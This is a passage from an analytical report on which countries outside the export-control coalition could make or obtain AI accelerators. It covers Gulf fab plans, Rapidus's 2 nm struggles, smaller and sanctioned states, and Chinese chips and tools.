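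TSMC has since expanded its plans for Arizona from $165 billion to $265 billion, according to The News International's *Trump set to launch major TSMC expansion* (2026). By early December 2026, neither TSMC nor Samsung had announced an agreement to build in the UAE or started construction there. MEED's *Gulf chip ambitions focus on design over fabs* (2026) valued the region's semiconductor projects at $833 million, about 0.05% of the global total of $1.68 trillion. India's Dholera fab will cost about 13 times as much as all the region's projects together.

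### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Alat, a Saudi investment company with $100 billion of backing from the country's sovereign wealth fund, planned to produce one million wafers by 2030 and earn about $10 billion from them, according to Gulf News' *Saudi Arabia launches semiconductor hub with SR1b fund*. The $100 billion is for many kinds of manufacturing, not just chips.

If Alat meant a million wafers a year, it would need slightly more capacity than one of GlobalFoundries' new fabs in New York. Revenue of $10,000 a wafer is more typical of a 7 nm process than a 28 nm one, so Alat would need either an advanced process or unusually valuable products. To meet the target, a fab would need to be well under construction by now, but MEED's regional total is far too small to include one.

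The Saudi government's National Semiconductor Hub focuses on chip design. Clarke reports in *Saudi Arabia plans US$266 million fund to attract chip design firms* that the hub has a fund of 1 billion riyals (about $267 million) and aims to attract 50 design firms by 2030. The fund works out to about $5 million per firm, far below NITI Aayog's estimate of what a state-of-the-art design company needs. Saudi design firms could eventually become the local customers that a fab needs, but for now they would have to send their designs to foreign foundries.

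Much larger sums are going into buying accelerators and housing them in data centres. AMD and the state-owned AI company Humain have announced an investment of up to $10 billion in AI infrastructure in Saudi Arabia and the United States (TradeArabia, *AMD, Saudi PIF unit to set up $10bn AI Infrastructure powerhouse*). In November 2026, Humain and its partner Infra signed financing deals worth $667 million (Arab News, *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026). The Chinese computer maker Lenovo was due to start production in Saudi Arabia in late 2026 (Hommadi, *Lenovo set to begin Saudi production in late 2026*, 2026). Its factory could help build the rest of the machine, but it won't make the chips.

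In September 2026 the Saudi communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, and Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, discussed a role in the kingdom for Intel's contract manufacturing business, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. A fab agreement would matter a great deal because Intel is one of the few companies with a leading-edge process, but so far the two sides have only held talks.

Qatar's recent projects are data centres. According to MEED, the Qatari developer Syntys began building a 20 MW centre in November 2026 and already runs the facilities for a national AI cloud that uses H100-generation Nvidia chips. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb for data-centre power, 20 MW would power about 14,000 H100s.

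| Activity | Gulf projects | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buying accelerators | Data centres in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar | Under way |
| Designing chips | Saudi hub for 50 firms | Fund announced, target date of 2030 |
| Packaging chips | Regional assembly projects | A priority, but on a small scale |
| Making wafers | GlobalFoundries in Abu Dhabi | Postponed in 2011, never built |
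| Making wafers | TSMC and Samsung in the UAE | Talks only |
| Making wafers | Alat in Saudi Arabia | Production target only |
| Making wafers | Intel in Saudi Arabia | Talks only |

Packaging may be the best place for the Gulf to start. The chip design expert Michael Bruck told AGBI (2024), a Gulf business publication, that the UAE and Saudi Arabia could start with less ambitious projects such as assembly and test plants. Such plants cost much less than a fab and would train technicians. But like Micron's plant in India, they would depend on dies from abroad.

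### Water, staff and suppliers

The industry analyst Dan Hutcheson names water and labour as the old obstacles to a Gulf fab (*TSMC's Arabian Flights*). Fabs repeatedly rinse wafers with ultrapure water because traces of minerals or particles can ruin a chip. Cabral says that Taiwan gets ten times as much rain as the UAE and that relying on desalination would add to costs (*What will it take for the UAE to become a semiconductor manufacturing hub?*).

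The extra cost would probably be small, however. Suppose a very large fab used 40,000 cubic metres of water a day and paid $1 per cubic metre for desalinated water, a high price by Gulf standards. The yearly bill would be

40,000 × 365 × $1 ≈ $15 million,

which is less than 0.1% of the cost of a $20 billion fab. At 4 kWh per cubic metre, desalination would draw about 7 MW, a small load for a Gulf power grid. Seawater also contains boron, which ordinary desalination removes poorly and which changes silicon's electrical properties, so the fab would need extra purification. These are manageable engineering problems for a rich state with a large desalination industry.

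Staffing is harder. Taipei Times reported that the UAE had no workforce capable of running a TSMC complex. TSMC's whole Arizona expansion should support more than 21,000 permanent jobs, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (2026). If jobs rise in proportion to spending, a $100 billion complex would support about 8,000 jobs. By comparison, Tata has sent just over 200 people to Taiwan to train for Dholera. Wei told Trump that even Arizona's expansion would be "very, very difficult" to finish in five years because of a shortage of skilled labour.

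The UAE could recruit many of the engineers it needs from abroad, since most of its residents are already foreigners and it can pay well. That would get a fab running sooner but do little to make its workforce secure. Foreign engineers can leave in a war, and their own governments may forbid the work, as the US did for Americans at advanced Chinese fabs in 2022. Training enough citizens to replace them would take many years.

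Suppliers are at least as hard to attract. Bob Johnson of the research firm Gartner told Cabral that a new chip hub needs agreements with "literally hundreds of companies" besides the chipmaker. Those companies have little reason to move for a single fab. Cabral cites estimates of $20–40 billion for one advanced fab and more than $100 billion for several fabs with packaging, testing and research. Two experts in the article expected the project to take at least five to seven years, and Mario Morales of the research firm IDC expected more than a decade.

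### War and foreign approval

Iranian attacks in 2026 added to the risk. Borouge, an Abu Dhabi petrochemicals producer, had to restore its Ruwais complex after the attacks, according to MEED. Around the start of April, drones killed one person in the UAE and Iranian missiles hit Qatari and Kuwaiti fuel tankers (MEED). In October Kuwait was still studying oil pipelines that would bypass the Strait of Hormuz.

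A chip fab is more fragile than a petrochemical plant. Even a brief power cut can spoil wafers inside the machines, and a long one can spoil many more as they wait between steps. If a fab starts 50,000 wafers a month and each takes three months to finish, it has 150,000 unfinished wafers at any time. At $10,000 per finished wafer, they would be worth up to $1.5 billion when complete. A data centre that lost power for as long would mostly lose some hours of computing, provided its chips survived.

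Taipei Times reported that some senior members of the Trump administration feared a TSMC complex in the UAE would draw money and managers away from Arizona, while others worried that it could help Iran or China. Washington can refuse to license shipments of finished chips and can oversee the data centres that receive them, but it cannot take back what engineers have learned about manufacturing if the UAE changes sides.

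U.S. officials already had doubts about the UAE's links with China. The Abu Dhabi AI company G42 agreed to divest from Huawei to allow a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft, but some Pentagon officials doubted that it would cut all its ties to China, according to Fortune (2025). A Gulf government could reassure them by giving Americans more control over the fab, but that would make its chip supply less independent.

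Taiwan's government would also have to approve a large TSMC investment, and its two-generation limit would keep the newest processes out of the Gulf. The fab could still make useful AI chips, but the Gulf would keep importing the best ones.

### Imported chips compared with a fab

Importing chips would give the Gulf far more computing power than building a fab, and much sooner. Fortune reported that in May 2025 the Trump administration was considering letting the UAE buy more than a million of Nvidia's leading chips. Even if each were only as fast as an H100, a million would provide about 15 times the computing power of the chips the hypothetical GlobalFoundries fab in Abu Dhabi would make in a year. At roughly $30,000 each, they would cost $30 billion, about as much as one advanced fab. Cabral reported in October 2025 that Washington had apparently approved the first exports.

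Data centres also make better use of the Gulf's energy. A million H100s would need about 1.4 GW by Epoch AI's rule of thumb, while a large fab needs a few hundred megawatts at most. Plentiful power is an advantage when data centres are struggling to get enough of it. Fabs depend more on skilled people and nearby suppliers.

A fab would bring the Gulf jobs, experience and a source of income besides oil, but it would not by itself supply the region with accelerators. TSMC would make most of the wafers for foreign designers, and the finished dies would still need South Korean or American HBM and advanced packaging, probably in Taiwan. To get chips made in its own fab, the UAE might then have to buy them from Nvidia under an American export licence.

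Imported chips even hold up better than a fab in a sudden cut-off. Chips that a Gulf company owns and runs can keep working for years without new deliveries, although failures will gradually reduce their number and the supplier may stop updating the software. But the stock ages, and each new generation needs another licence. A fab could avoid that problem only if it also had a secure supply of memory, packaging and designs.

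### A hosted fab as a bargaining asset

A large fab might still be worth having because a state that hosts part of the world's chip supply can retaliate if others cut it off. If each of the six fabs that TSMC and the UAE discussed started 20,000 wafers a month, together they would start 120,000, nearly three-quarters of Zeng's figure for TSMC's 3 nm process. If Abu Dhabi stopped shipping those chips during a shortage, it would hurt Nvidia, Apple and the American economy. Washington would have to consider that before refusing the UAE anything important.

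The fab could also become less dependent over time. Local engineers would learn to maintain the tools, suppliers might open plants nearby, and a later contract could guarantee the UAE a share of the wafers. The American officials who worried about TSMC's know-how evidently thought some of it would stay in the UAE.

However, the UAE's threat would work only once, and only briefly. TSMC would run the fab and could withdraw its engineers, and ASML and the American toolmakers could stop servicing the machines. Under the terms discussed in 2024, the UAE would have paid for the fab, so an idle complex would cost Abu Dhabi more than it cost TSMC. The Gulf states also rely on American air defences against Iran, which gives Washington a much stronger threat.

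Abu Dhabi's influence would therefore be most useful in smaller disputes, where neither side wanted to close the fab. Abu Dhabi might get faster approval for Nvidia chips, for example, or better terms when TSMC wanted to expand. These gains would be valuable to a country that already depends on American chips, but Abu Dhabi would get them only by maintaining good relations with TSMC and its toolmakers.

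## Other candidates, from Japan to Vietnam and Iran

The Gulf states have money but few chip engineers or suppliers. Japan has all three, and because it belongs to the export-control coalition, nobody withholds tools from it. But Japanese companies had fallen far behind in advanced logic chips by 2022, when eight of them, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded Rapidus. The company plans to start with 2 nm chips. Its progress gives a rough minimum for how hard it is to enter at the leading edge, since few other newcomers could expect as much help.

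### How Rapidus got started

Rapidus licenses its process from IBM. About 150 Japanese engineers went to IBM's research site in Albany, New York, to learn it, and around 70 had returned by mid-2025, according to Electronics For You's *Japan's Rapidus enters elite semiconductor league with 2nm prototype*. In a second deal, IBM agreed to supply technology for packaging several dies together (IBM, 2024).

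Rapidus built its factory quickly. Construction began at Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido, in September 2023. The company installed an EUV machine in December 2024 and made its first exposure the following April, according to ServeTheHome's *Rapidus Starts 2nm Gate All Around Prototype Production at IIM-1*. In July, 22 months after construction began, Rapidus (2025) announced prototypes of its 2 nm transistor, which has a gate-all-around design, in which the electrode that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side. India's Dholera fab will probably take about four years from approval to its first wafer, on a far easier process.

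Most of Rapidus's money comes from the state. By April 2026 the Japanese government had approved 2.354 trillion yen (about $15 billion) for research and development at the company, Reuters reported. This is about as much as India's Semicon 2.0 budget. The government has also bought 250 billion yen of shares, and 32 companies invested 167.6 billion yen in early 2026, according to Design & Reuse's *Rapidus Completes 150 Billion Yen Funding Round from Japan Government*. Private investors have therefore supplied about 6% of the total so far.

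Rapidus will need roughly twice as much before it can produce in volume. heise's *Chip manufacturer Rapidus presents its first 2-nanometer wafer* puts the capital requirement at $34 billion. The government is considering raising its shareholding to 650 billion yen by 2029, and Rapidus plans to borrow about 2 trillion yen from banks, according to 권 (2026) in *日정부, 라피더스에 2029년까지 2.1조원 추가 출자 검토*. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Invests More in Chipmaker Rapidus* also reports a possible 300 billion yen of research aid for fiscal 2027. If all of this arrives, the total will be about 5.5 trillion yen, close to heise's figure. But the bank loans are the largest part still to come, and banks will want to see working chips before they lend.

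### Working transistors, but no working memory

In November 2026 several news organisations reported that Rapidus could not yet make usable SRAM, the fast memory that sits on a logic chip beside its arithmetic units. According to *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (东方财富网, 2026), Rapidus needed stable SRAM by the summer to stay on schedule and was at least several months behind. *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) also reports that the company's transistors work but its memory cells do not.

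SRAM is a much harder test than a single transistor. Each cell stores one bit, usually in six closely matched transistors, and an accelerator has a great many cells. The H100's main on-chip cache holds 50 MB, or about 400 million bits. For an even chance that every cell works, each cell's probability of failure must be below

ln 2 / (4 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁹,

or fewer than two failures per billion cells. Designers include spare rows and error correction, so the real requirement is looser, but a process that makes good transistors most of the time is still nowhere near it.

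Rapidus initially stood by its schedule. On 13 November its president, Atsuyoshi Koike, said volume production would start between late 2027 and early 2028, according to DIGITIMES's *Rapidus社長明確表態 2奈米晶片最快2027年底量產* (2026). Japan's industry ministry also rejected the reports of a delay. The Japanese magazine FACTA disagreed, arguing in *スクープ！／ラピダス「27年度量産」絶望* (2026) that the process design kit, which contains the rules and electrical models a customer needs to design a chip for a particular fab, was in serious trouble.

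FACTA was largely right about the kit. In early December Rapidus delayed its more demanding chips until the fiscal year ending in March 2029 or later, though it still plans to produce some chips by March 2028, according to البيان's *«رابيدوس» اليابانية تؤجل إنتاج بعض رقائقها المتقدمة إلى 2029* (2026). According to a Nikkei report summarised by Faisal (2026) in *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*, a standard kit for car and robot chips should be ready in early 2027, and a high-performance kit for data-centre AI chips around 2028. Early production of the standard chips will probably be small.

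Rapidus blames its customers' rising demands. That is plausible, since AI chip designs are changing fast. But TSMC has demanding customers too, and it was making 2 nm chips steadily for Apple by the summer of 2026. Designers will also need time after they receive the high-performance kit. Even Google's first TPU, a far simpler chip, took 15 months. Rapidus therefore looks unlikely to deliver large numbers of accelerators before late 2029.

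Rapidus also needs customers. It has talked to more than 60 potential ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus secures $1.7 billion from Japan's government and private investors*, but *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) noted that in July it still had no committed customer for large volumes. To help create demand, the government will give Fujitsu and IBM Japan up to 76 billion yen to develop AI chips that they expect Rapidus to make, according to GMT8 Press' *The Japanese government will provide additional support of over 600 billion yen* (2026). Reuters confirms the support but not the amount or the choice of fab.

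### Why Rapidus would strengthen the coalition

A working 2 nm fab would matter for AI even at low volume. Suppose Rapidus started 6,000 wafers a month, used half of them for accelerators the size of an H100, and got working chips from 30% of the dies. Its yearly output would be

6,000 × 12 × 0.5 × 63 × 0.30 ≈ 680,000 chips.

Each chip should be faster than an H100, which TSMC makes on an older process, so this small fab could probably match Huawei's expected 880,000 H100-equivalents for 2026. A mature fab would need many times as many wafers to do the same.

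The chips would still be under the coalition's control. The process comes from an American company and the EUV machine from a Dutch one, and Japan has its own export controls. The Japanese government also holds a "golden share", which lets it veto major decisions, according to Jiji Press' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds*. The government normally limits itself to 11.5% of the votes, but can take up to 60% if Rapidus gets into financial difficulty. Rapidus would almost certainly refuse any buyer that TSMC turns away for legal reasons.

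Rapidus would mainly protect Japan and its allies against losing Taiwan's fabs in a war or an earthquake. It is also trying to do more of the work in one place, and *Rapidus links 2nm chips, HBM and advanced packaging in AI foundry strategy* (Li, 2026) describes packaging and testing as a central part of the plan. HBM would still have to come from one of the three established makers, though one of them, Micron, has a large memory plant in Hiroshima.

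Rapidus got its building, its tools and a first transistor in under two years. It then struggled with the manufacturing process, despite IBM's help and Japan's many materials suppliers. This is discouraging for states outside the coalition, because a government without those advantages would reach the same problem later and have less help solving it.

### Vietnam and Malaysia

There is much less evidence on the remaining candidates. Governments often announce a node and an opening date without disclosing tool orders or output, so only rough comparisons are possible.

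Vietnam has the most interesting new project. Viettel, a telecoms and defence group owned by the defence ministry, began building the country's first wafer fab near Hanoi in January 2026. It aims to start trial production by the end of 2027 and spend the following years improving the process. Press reports give the node as 32 nm, but there is little reliable information about the fab's capacity, its toolmakers or who will license the process. Vietnam's other chip plants, including Intel's very large one, package and test chips made abroad.

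Vietnam's first fab would probably be small. In March 2025 the government approved a plan for a fab costing at least 12.8 trillion dong, or about $500 million. If Viettel paid as much per unit of capacity as Tata is paying at Dholera, that would buy capacity for about 2,300 wafers a month. If every wafer carried chips like Google's first TPU and the yield was 40%, the fab would produce about 20,000 H100-equivalents a year, measured by memory bandwidth. Viettel, which is owned by the military, might be more willing than Tata to use its fab this way. But a 32 nm fab needs immersion lithography or a lot of multiple patterning, and Vietnam cannot service such tools alone. Its close ties with Washington, Beijing and Moscow give it some choice of supplier, but also give each of them reasons to attach conditions.

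Malaysia starts from a stronger position. It does about 13% of the world's chip packaging and testing, mostly for foreign companies, and Intel has been building an advanced packaging plant in Penang. Malaysia also has wafer fabs, the best known being SilTerra in Kulim. SilTerra's 200 mm line makes chips at roughly 180 to 110 nm and can process around 40,000 wafers a month.

If SilTerra used every wafer for AI chips at 110 nm, it would produce about 36,000 H100-equivalents a year in raw operations, based on the scaling used earlier for old nodes. This is more than three times the equivalent figure for all of Russia's fabs in 2022. But the chips alone would draw about 400 MW, and SilTerra would have to abandon its customers.

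Malaysia's government is more interested in moving from packaging into design. It promised at least $5.3 billion of support in its 2024 semiconductor strategy, and in 2025 it agreed to pay Arm $250 million over ten years for access to chip designs and training. Local companies would still send advanced designs to foreign foundries.

SilTerra's legal position is unusual because its tools come largely from coalition countries, but a Chinese investment fund took 40% of the company when Malaysia's sovereign wealth fund sold it in 2021. The suspended American rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies applies to stakes of 50% or more, so this stake alone would not trigger it. Malaysia also depends heavily on foreign chip companies for jobs and exports, and it has more to lose from a dispute with Washington than from not making its own accelerators.

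### Brazil and Turkey

Brazil shows that a state can lose interest in a small fab. The state-owned company CEITEC, in Porto Alegre, started with used equipment from Motorola and a 600 nm process from the German chipmaker X-FAB. It made simple chips for products such as cattle tags. Jair Bolsonaro's government decided to close the company, and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government reversed the decision in 2023. CEITEC has since turned to silicon carbide power devices, which are useful in electric cars but cannot run an AI model. Other Brazilian companies package imported memory dies. Brazil has no funded fab for modern logic, and until it has one, its political ties to both Washington and Beijing matter little to its chip supply.

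Turkey has a clearer military motive, because its arms industry exports drones and wants parts that foreign governments can't withhold. TÜBİTAK, the state research agency, has a laboratory that makes small batches of chips at around 250 nm. In 2024 the government launched a $5 billion programme to attract chip factories, aiming for roughly 65 nm, but there is no good evidence that any company has bought the tools for one. TÜBİTAK's laboratory relies on Western equipment and research partners. As a NATO member, Turkey can buy more freely than Belarus or Iran, but the United States sanctioned its defence procurement agency in 2020 for buying Russian air-defence missiles.

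Both countries' present fabs are very far from being able to make a useful AI chip. By the density scaling used earlier, a 28 nm chip has about 80 times as many transistors per square millimetre as a 250 nm chip, and about 460 times as many as a 600 nm chip.

### Belarus, Iran and North Korea

Belarus has an older and more complete industry. Integral, a state-owned chipmaker in Minsk, makes chips down to about 350 nm on 200 mm wafers and sells many of them to Russian arms manufacturers. It uses both imported machines and tools from Planar, ZNTC's partner in building Russian steppers. Reliable figures for its current capacity are hard to find. Western sanctions restrict its access to new tools, and its dependence on Russian orders limits its ability to set its own strategy.

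Integral's chips are good enough for missile electronics and power supplies. A 350 nm chip could run only a tiny AI model, and Integral would have to improve a great deal just to match Mikron's 90 nm process.

Iran has good university engineers and a long record of getting around sanctions, but there is no reliable public evidence of an Iranian fab in commercial production at any modern node. Its weapons suggest that it still depends on imports. Ukrainian intelligence officers who took apart an Iranian Shahed-136 drone traced 40 of 52 components to American companies. If Iran had a secret 90 nm line, it would have good reason to use it for parts that its enemies keep trying to cut off, although the drone doesn't prove that Iran can't make chips, since imported ones may be cheaper and better.

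North Korea is harder still to assess. South Korean accounts describe a plant in Pyongyang that made simple integrated circuits from the 1980s, with features several thousand nanometres wide. In March 2024 South Korea's intelligence service said North Korean hackers had stolen product designs and photographs from two makers of chip equipment, and suggested that Pyongyang might be preparing to make its own chips. The designs would help engineers copy simple tools, but a working process also requires pure materials and years of adjustment. A 2017 UN resolution also bans member states from selling industrial machinery to North Korea, although Russia and China do not always enforce such bans.

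| State | Computing output | Memory and packaging | Secure inputs | Legal freedom | Escape from observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | None yet, potentially large | Packaging planned, foreign-owned HBM makers | Strong in materials, needs Dutch and American tools | None, as a coalition member | Very poor |
| Vietnam | Small if the fab works | Foreign-owned packaging, no DRAM | Weak | Moderate, licence terms unknown | Moderate, because the army owns the fab |
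| Malaysia | Small, at about 110 nm | Strong packaging, no DRAM | Weak | Moderate | Poor, with many foreign companies present |
| Brazil | Almost none | Packages imported memory | Weak | Moderate | Poor |
| Turkey | Almost none | Little of either | Weak | Moderate, as a NATO member | Moderate for military work |
| Belarus | Almost none, at about 350 nm | Basic packaging, no modern DRAM | Old tools, some domestic | High in practice, under sanctions | Moderate |
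| Iran | No confirmed output | No confirmed capacity | Weak, with smuggled parts | High in practice, under sanctions | Good, but little to hide |
| North Korea | No confirmed modern output | No confirmed capacity | Very weak | High in practice, under sanctions | Very good, but little to hide |

Countries in the table with lower output tend to have more legal freedom. This is partly because a government under sanctions does not have to accept the conditions it would otherwise accept in exchange for tools. It is also partly because countries that already had strong chip industries became members of the coalition because of those industries.

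### Pooling skills

Several of these states might together manage steps that none could manage alone, for example if one supplied lithography, another packaging and a third the engineers. ASML and its suppliers already share work this way.

A simple model shows when it would help. Let c(i, s) be how well country i can perform step s. The group can use its best member for each step, but the finished chip is limited by the group's worst step, so its capability is

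C = min over s of [max over i of c(i, s)].

Pooling raises C only if some member is good at the step that limits the others, so adding more members with the same weakness doesn't help.

The sanctioned states are mostly weak at the same steps. In a joint effort, Belarus would bring Planar's experience with lithography, Integral's production lines and workers trained on old equipment. Iran would bring engineers and networks for buying restricted parts, and North Korea would bring stolen designs and secrecy. Russia would be the natural leader because it has the group's best logic process, at 90 nm, and its best domestic lithography, a prototype 130 nm stepper. None of them can make modern DRAM, fine photoresist or large high-quality wafers in volume, and none has a full set of etching, deposition and inspection tools for 28 nm. Iran and North Korea would add almost nothing to C.

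Russia and Belarus are already trying a small version of this. They share a language, Soviet technical standards and decades of cooperation, yet their 130 nm stepper has taken five years to reach acceptance tests. A group with less in common would probably work more slowly.

The Soviet bloc is a larger precedent. Its members divided up work on computers and chips, and East Germany had Zeiss's historic optics works at Jena. East Germany showed off a one-megabit memory chip in 1988, about two years after Japanese companies had begun mass production of theirs, and never made it in large numbers. The bloc had far more industry than today's sanctioned states, the technology of the 1980s was much simpler, and buying Western tools illegally was easier because the machines did not need constant software support. But the bloc suffered from central planning, which a modern group might avoid.

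A group of less isolated countries has better prospects. Malaysia could package chips and run processes around 110 nm, and Vietnam could run finer processes if Viettel's fab succeeds. Turkey's arms companies would be willing customers, and Brazil could add a large consumer market. Together they could plausibly design, make and package small AI chips for drones, cameras and industrial machines. But they would buy nearly all their tools, wafers, photoresist and DRAM from the coalition or China. In the model, their scores would rise on steps where foreign help is easy to buy but not on the hardest steps.

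If the two groups worked together, the less isolated one would be worse off. Malaysia or Turkey could lose tool servicing and foreign investors by working with Iran or North Korea, and would gain little useful technology.

Pooling demand is more promising than pooling skills. Yield improves with practice, so three countries that each need 2,000 wafers a month would learn faster by filling a single 6,000-wafer fab. A shared fab could also spread the cost of masks over more chips. Deciding where to put it would be difficult, because the host could seize the output in a crisis, so the members would depend on one another instead of on Taiwan.

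## Chinese equipment and chips as a source for other countries

China has the most complete chip industry outside the export-control coalition, so a government that the coalition refuses to supply would naturally look there. China could sell it finished accelerators, chipmaking tools, or a whole fab with a process licence. Accelerators would provide computing power quickly but not the ability to make more chips. Tools could keep an existing fab running or expand it, and a licensed fab could make chips for as long as its supplies lasted.

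### Huawei's offers abroad

*Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Huawei had spent more than a year trying to sell its Ascend accelerators abroad without completing a deal. In 2025 Huawei offered a couple of thousand of its second-best chips to buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, because it could not make enough of the better 910C. In May of that year a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would deploy 3,000 Ascend chips, but the government withdrew the statement within days.

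Huawei's bid in Egypt is much better documented. In August 2026 it offered to build government data centres within 12 months, with 1,408 chips from its newest Ascend 950 series for training and another 600, either 950s or older 910Bs, for inference. *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (Adeli, 2026) notes that this would be the first known export of Huawei's most advanced processors. It would also be very small, since Huawei makes 2,008 chips in half a day. At the average speed implied by Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei's 2026 output, those chips equal at most about 1,200 H100s.

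The US State Department still took Huawei's bid seriously enough to start assembling a rival one from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Cairo in early September, and soon afterwards Egypt announced a $1 billion, 200 MW data centre built on Nvidia technology (Lee, 2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*). If half of that money went on accelerators at $30,000 each, Egypt would get about 17,000, eight times as many as Huawei offered. Egypt could also accept Huawei's smaller bid.

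Malaysia has come closest to choosing Huawei. In September its government was leaning towards the 910C for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million), but it had signed nothing and the number of chips was unclear (Stan, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*). A person familiar with the discussions said the government saw the choice as purely commercial (Сизов, 2026, *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*).

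In 2025 the United States warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910C chip anywhere in the world could violate American export rules. American officials presume that the chips were made with American technology and without the required licence, and American law restricts dealing in goods made in breach of it. No government has yet openly defied the warning.

Malaysia would take a considerable risk by buying Chinese chips. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, about 200 times the budget of the national AI project. In November it told data centres to comply with American chip rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). But the same rules have made American supply less reliable. The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026) reported a halt in supply, which would give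 any buyer in the region a reason to want a second supplier.

Russia has much less to lose, since it already can't buy American accelerators legally. Yet Chinese accelerators do not seem to be arriving in large numbers. Complete systems with Chinese graphics processors may reach the Russian market in 2027, according to Vedomosti's *ПАКи с китайскими GPU могут выйти на российский рынок в 2027 году* (2026), but companies in the market don't yet expect them to replace Nvidia's chips on a large scale. CNews' *Россия ищет замену Nvidia*, a guide to Chinese accelerators for Russian buyers, describes those buyers as severely short of chips.

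### Renting computing instead of selling chips

Huawei's first large export may be computing time. On 30 November 2026 its cloud division began renting clusters of Ascend 950s to overseas customers, two months after launching the service in China (TechNode, *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets*, 2026). Demand is strong in Southeast Asia and the UAE, and some observers think Russia could benefit too, according to IT Reseller's *Huawei soll seine KI-Cluster nun weltweit vermieten* (2026). In June Huawei was also studying whether to run the chips in its Latin American cloud, but gave no timetable (Patrick, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, 2026).

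Some of this computing stays in China. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) describes a cluster in the southern port of Shantou that cost 1 billion yuan ($150 million) and stands beside a landing station for undersea cables. Foreign users send their data to Shantou and get back the model's output.

Renting out computing capacity suits Huawei much better than it suits a foreign government, because Huawei keeps the hardware and can later return the capacity to Chinese customers. Huawei could also cut off the government's access within hours.

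### Whether China has accelerators to spare

Huawei can sell in China everything it makes. It was aiming to produce 750,000 of the Ascend 950PR, one of the two versions of the 950, in 2026 and expected $12 billion in revenue from AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions*. ByteDance's $5.6 billion order equals nearly half of that revenue. Huawei can't quickly make more, because SMIC's yields are weak and production takes an estimated eight months (Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*). CNews reported in September that Chinese companies had raised prices for new AI chips by up to 50% in two months as memory became more expensive, which they could hardly have done if they had unsold stock.

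Huawei offered Egypt the other version, the 950DT, which is probably even scarcer because it needs faster memory. ServerNews reports that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips at one site in Inner Mongolia. That is two-thirds as many accelerators as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make with Chinese HBM in 2026.

The American restrictions that gave Malaysia a reason to buy from Huawei are now also raising demand inside China, by giving Huawei's biggest customers a reason to buy more. Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026) reported that the three companies were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers. They had been renting Nvidia computing abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia, until the November rule made that harder.

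China could still export a small number of chips without having a surplus. Dividing Huawei's expected revenue by Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million accelerators gives a rough price of $8,000 each. If Malaysia spent its entire project budget on chips at that price, it would get about 60,000, or 4% of Huawei's 2026 output. It would actually get fewer, because much of the money would go on servers and buildings. Sberbank's possible 500-billion-rouble supercomputer (about $6.6 billion) would take far more. If half the money went on Huawei chips, the bank would need about 400,000, more than a quarter of a year's output. Beijing could supply Malaysia as a political favour, but a Russian order of that size would leave Chinese companies badly short of chips.

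### Chinese chipmaking tools

China's toolmakers are strong in some steps and weak in others. The table gives a rough idea of what they can supply.

| Step | Main Chinese makers | Level | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | AMEC, Naura | 28 nm, and some steps at 7 nm and finer | The deepest and most precise etches |
| Deposition | Naura, Piotech | 28 nm, and some finer steps | Some films only a few atoms thick |
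| Cleaning | ACM Research's Shanghai company, Naura | 28 nm and finer | Few |
| Lithography | SMEE, Yuliangsheng | About 90 nm, with 28 nm machines in testing in 2025 | Lenses, wafer stages and light sources |
| Inspection | Skyverse, SiCarrier | Some measurements at 28 nm | Finding the smallest defects |

AMEC's etching machines are good enough that TSMC has used them on advanced processes, and ACM Research has supplied cleaning tools to SK hynix in South Korea. But in 2025 TSMC was reportedly removing Chinese tools from its 2 nm lines, partly because of a proposed American law against buying them. There may be other foreign sales, and those to sanctioned countries would be the hardest to trace. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, earns most of its money in China, where the government has reportedly been telling fabs to buy at least half of the tools for new capacity from domestic companies.

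SiCarrier, a toolmaker with close links to Huawei, showed about 30 tools at a trade fair in Shanghai in March 2025, including tools for etching, deposition and inspection. Tools shown at trade fairs may be years from reliable production. Later that year SMIC was testing an immersion lithography machine from Yuliangsheng, a company connected to SiCarrier. SMEE has long offered a 90 nm scanner, but Chinese fabs have mostly continued to buy ASML's machines, which suggests that ASML's are better.

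A fab is limited by its weakest step, so one equipped only with proven Chinese tools would make chips at about 90 nm. Russia's Mikron, in Zelenograd, can already do that. Chinese tools could still help Russia a lot by replacing worn-out etching and deposition machines, and a Chinese scanner might arrive sooner than ZNTC's 130 nm stepper. But Russia could not use Chinese tools to make 28 nm chips until Yuliangsheng or SMEE could deliver immersion lithography machines that work in volume production.

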